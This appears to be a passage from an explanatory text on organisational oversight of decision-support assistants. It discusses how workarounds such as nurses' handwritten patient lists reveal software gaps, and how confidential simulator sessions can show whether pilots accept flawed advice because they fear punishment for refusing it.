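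Workarounds leave traces in other places. Pilots may call dispatch before opening the assistant, or use a weather app on their own tablets. Nurses may silence an alert and keep a handwritten list of the patients they are worried about. Before forbidding a workaround, the operator should find out what it does better than the assistant. A handwritten list that includes patients the software misses is useful information, and banning such lists would make them harder to find.

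The hardest case to detect is when crews keep accepting advice because they are punished for refusing it. Suppose an airline announces that its assistant overstates the safety margin at short runways, and tells pilots to check such advice carefully. Pilots accepted 96% of this advice before the announcement and still accept 96% a month later, with no fix installed. They may not have read the warning, they may be checking the advice and finding it sound, or they may think that refusing it will get them into trouble.

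A confidential simulator session can help separate these explanations. The airline gives pilots similar cases, some with bad advice, and keeps the results from their managers. If the pilots accept 96% of the advice there too, including most of the bad advice, the warning or the training has probably failed. If they reject most of the bad advice in the simulator but accept similar advice in service, pressure is a likely cause, and the airline should look at what happened to the last few pilots who refused advice.
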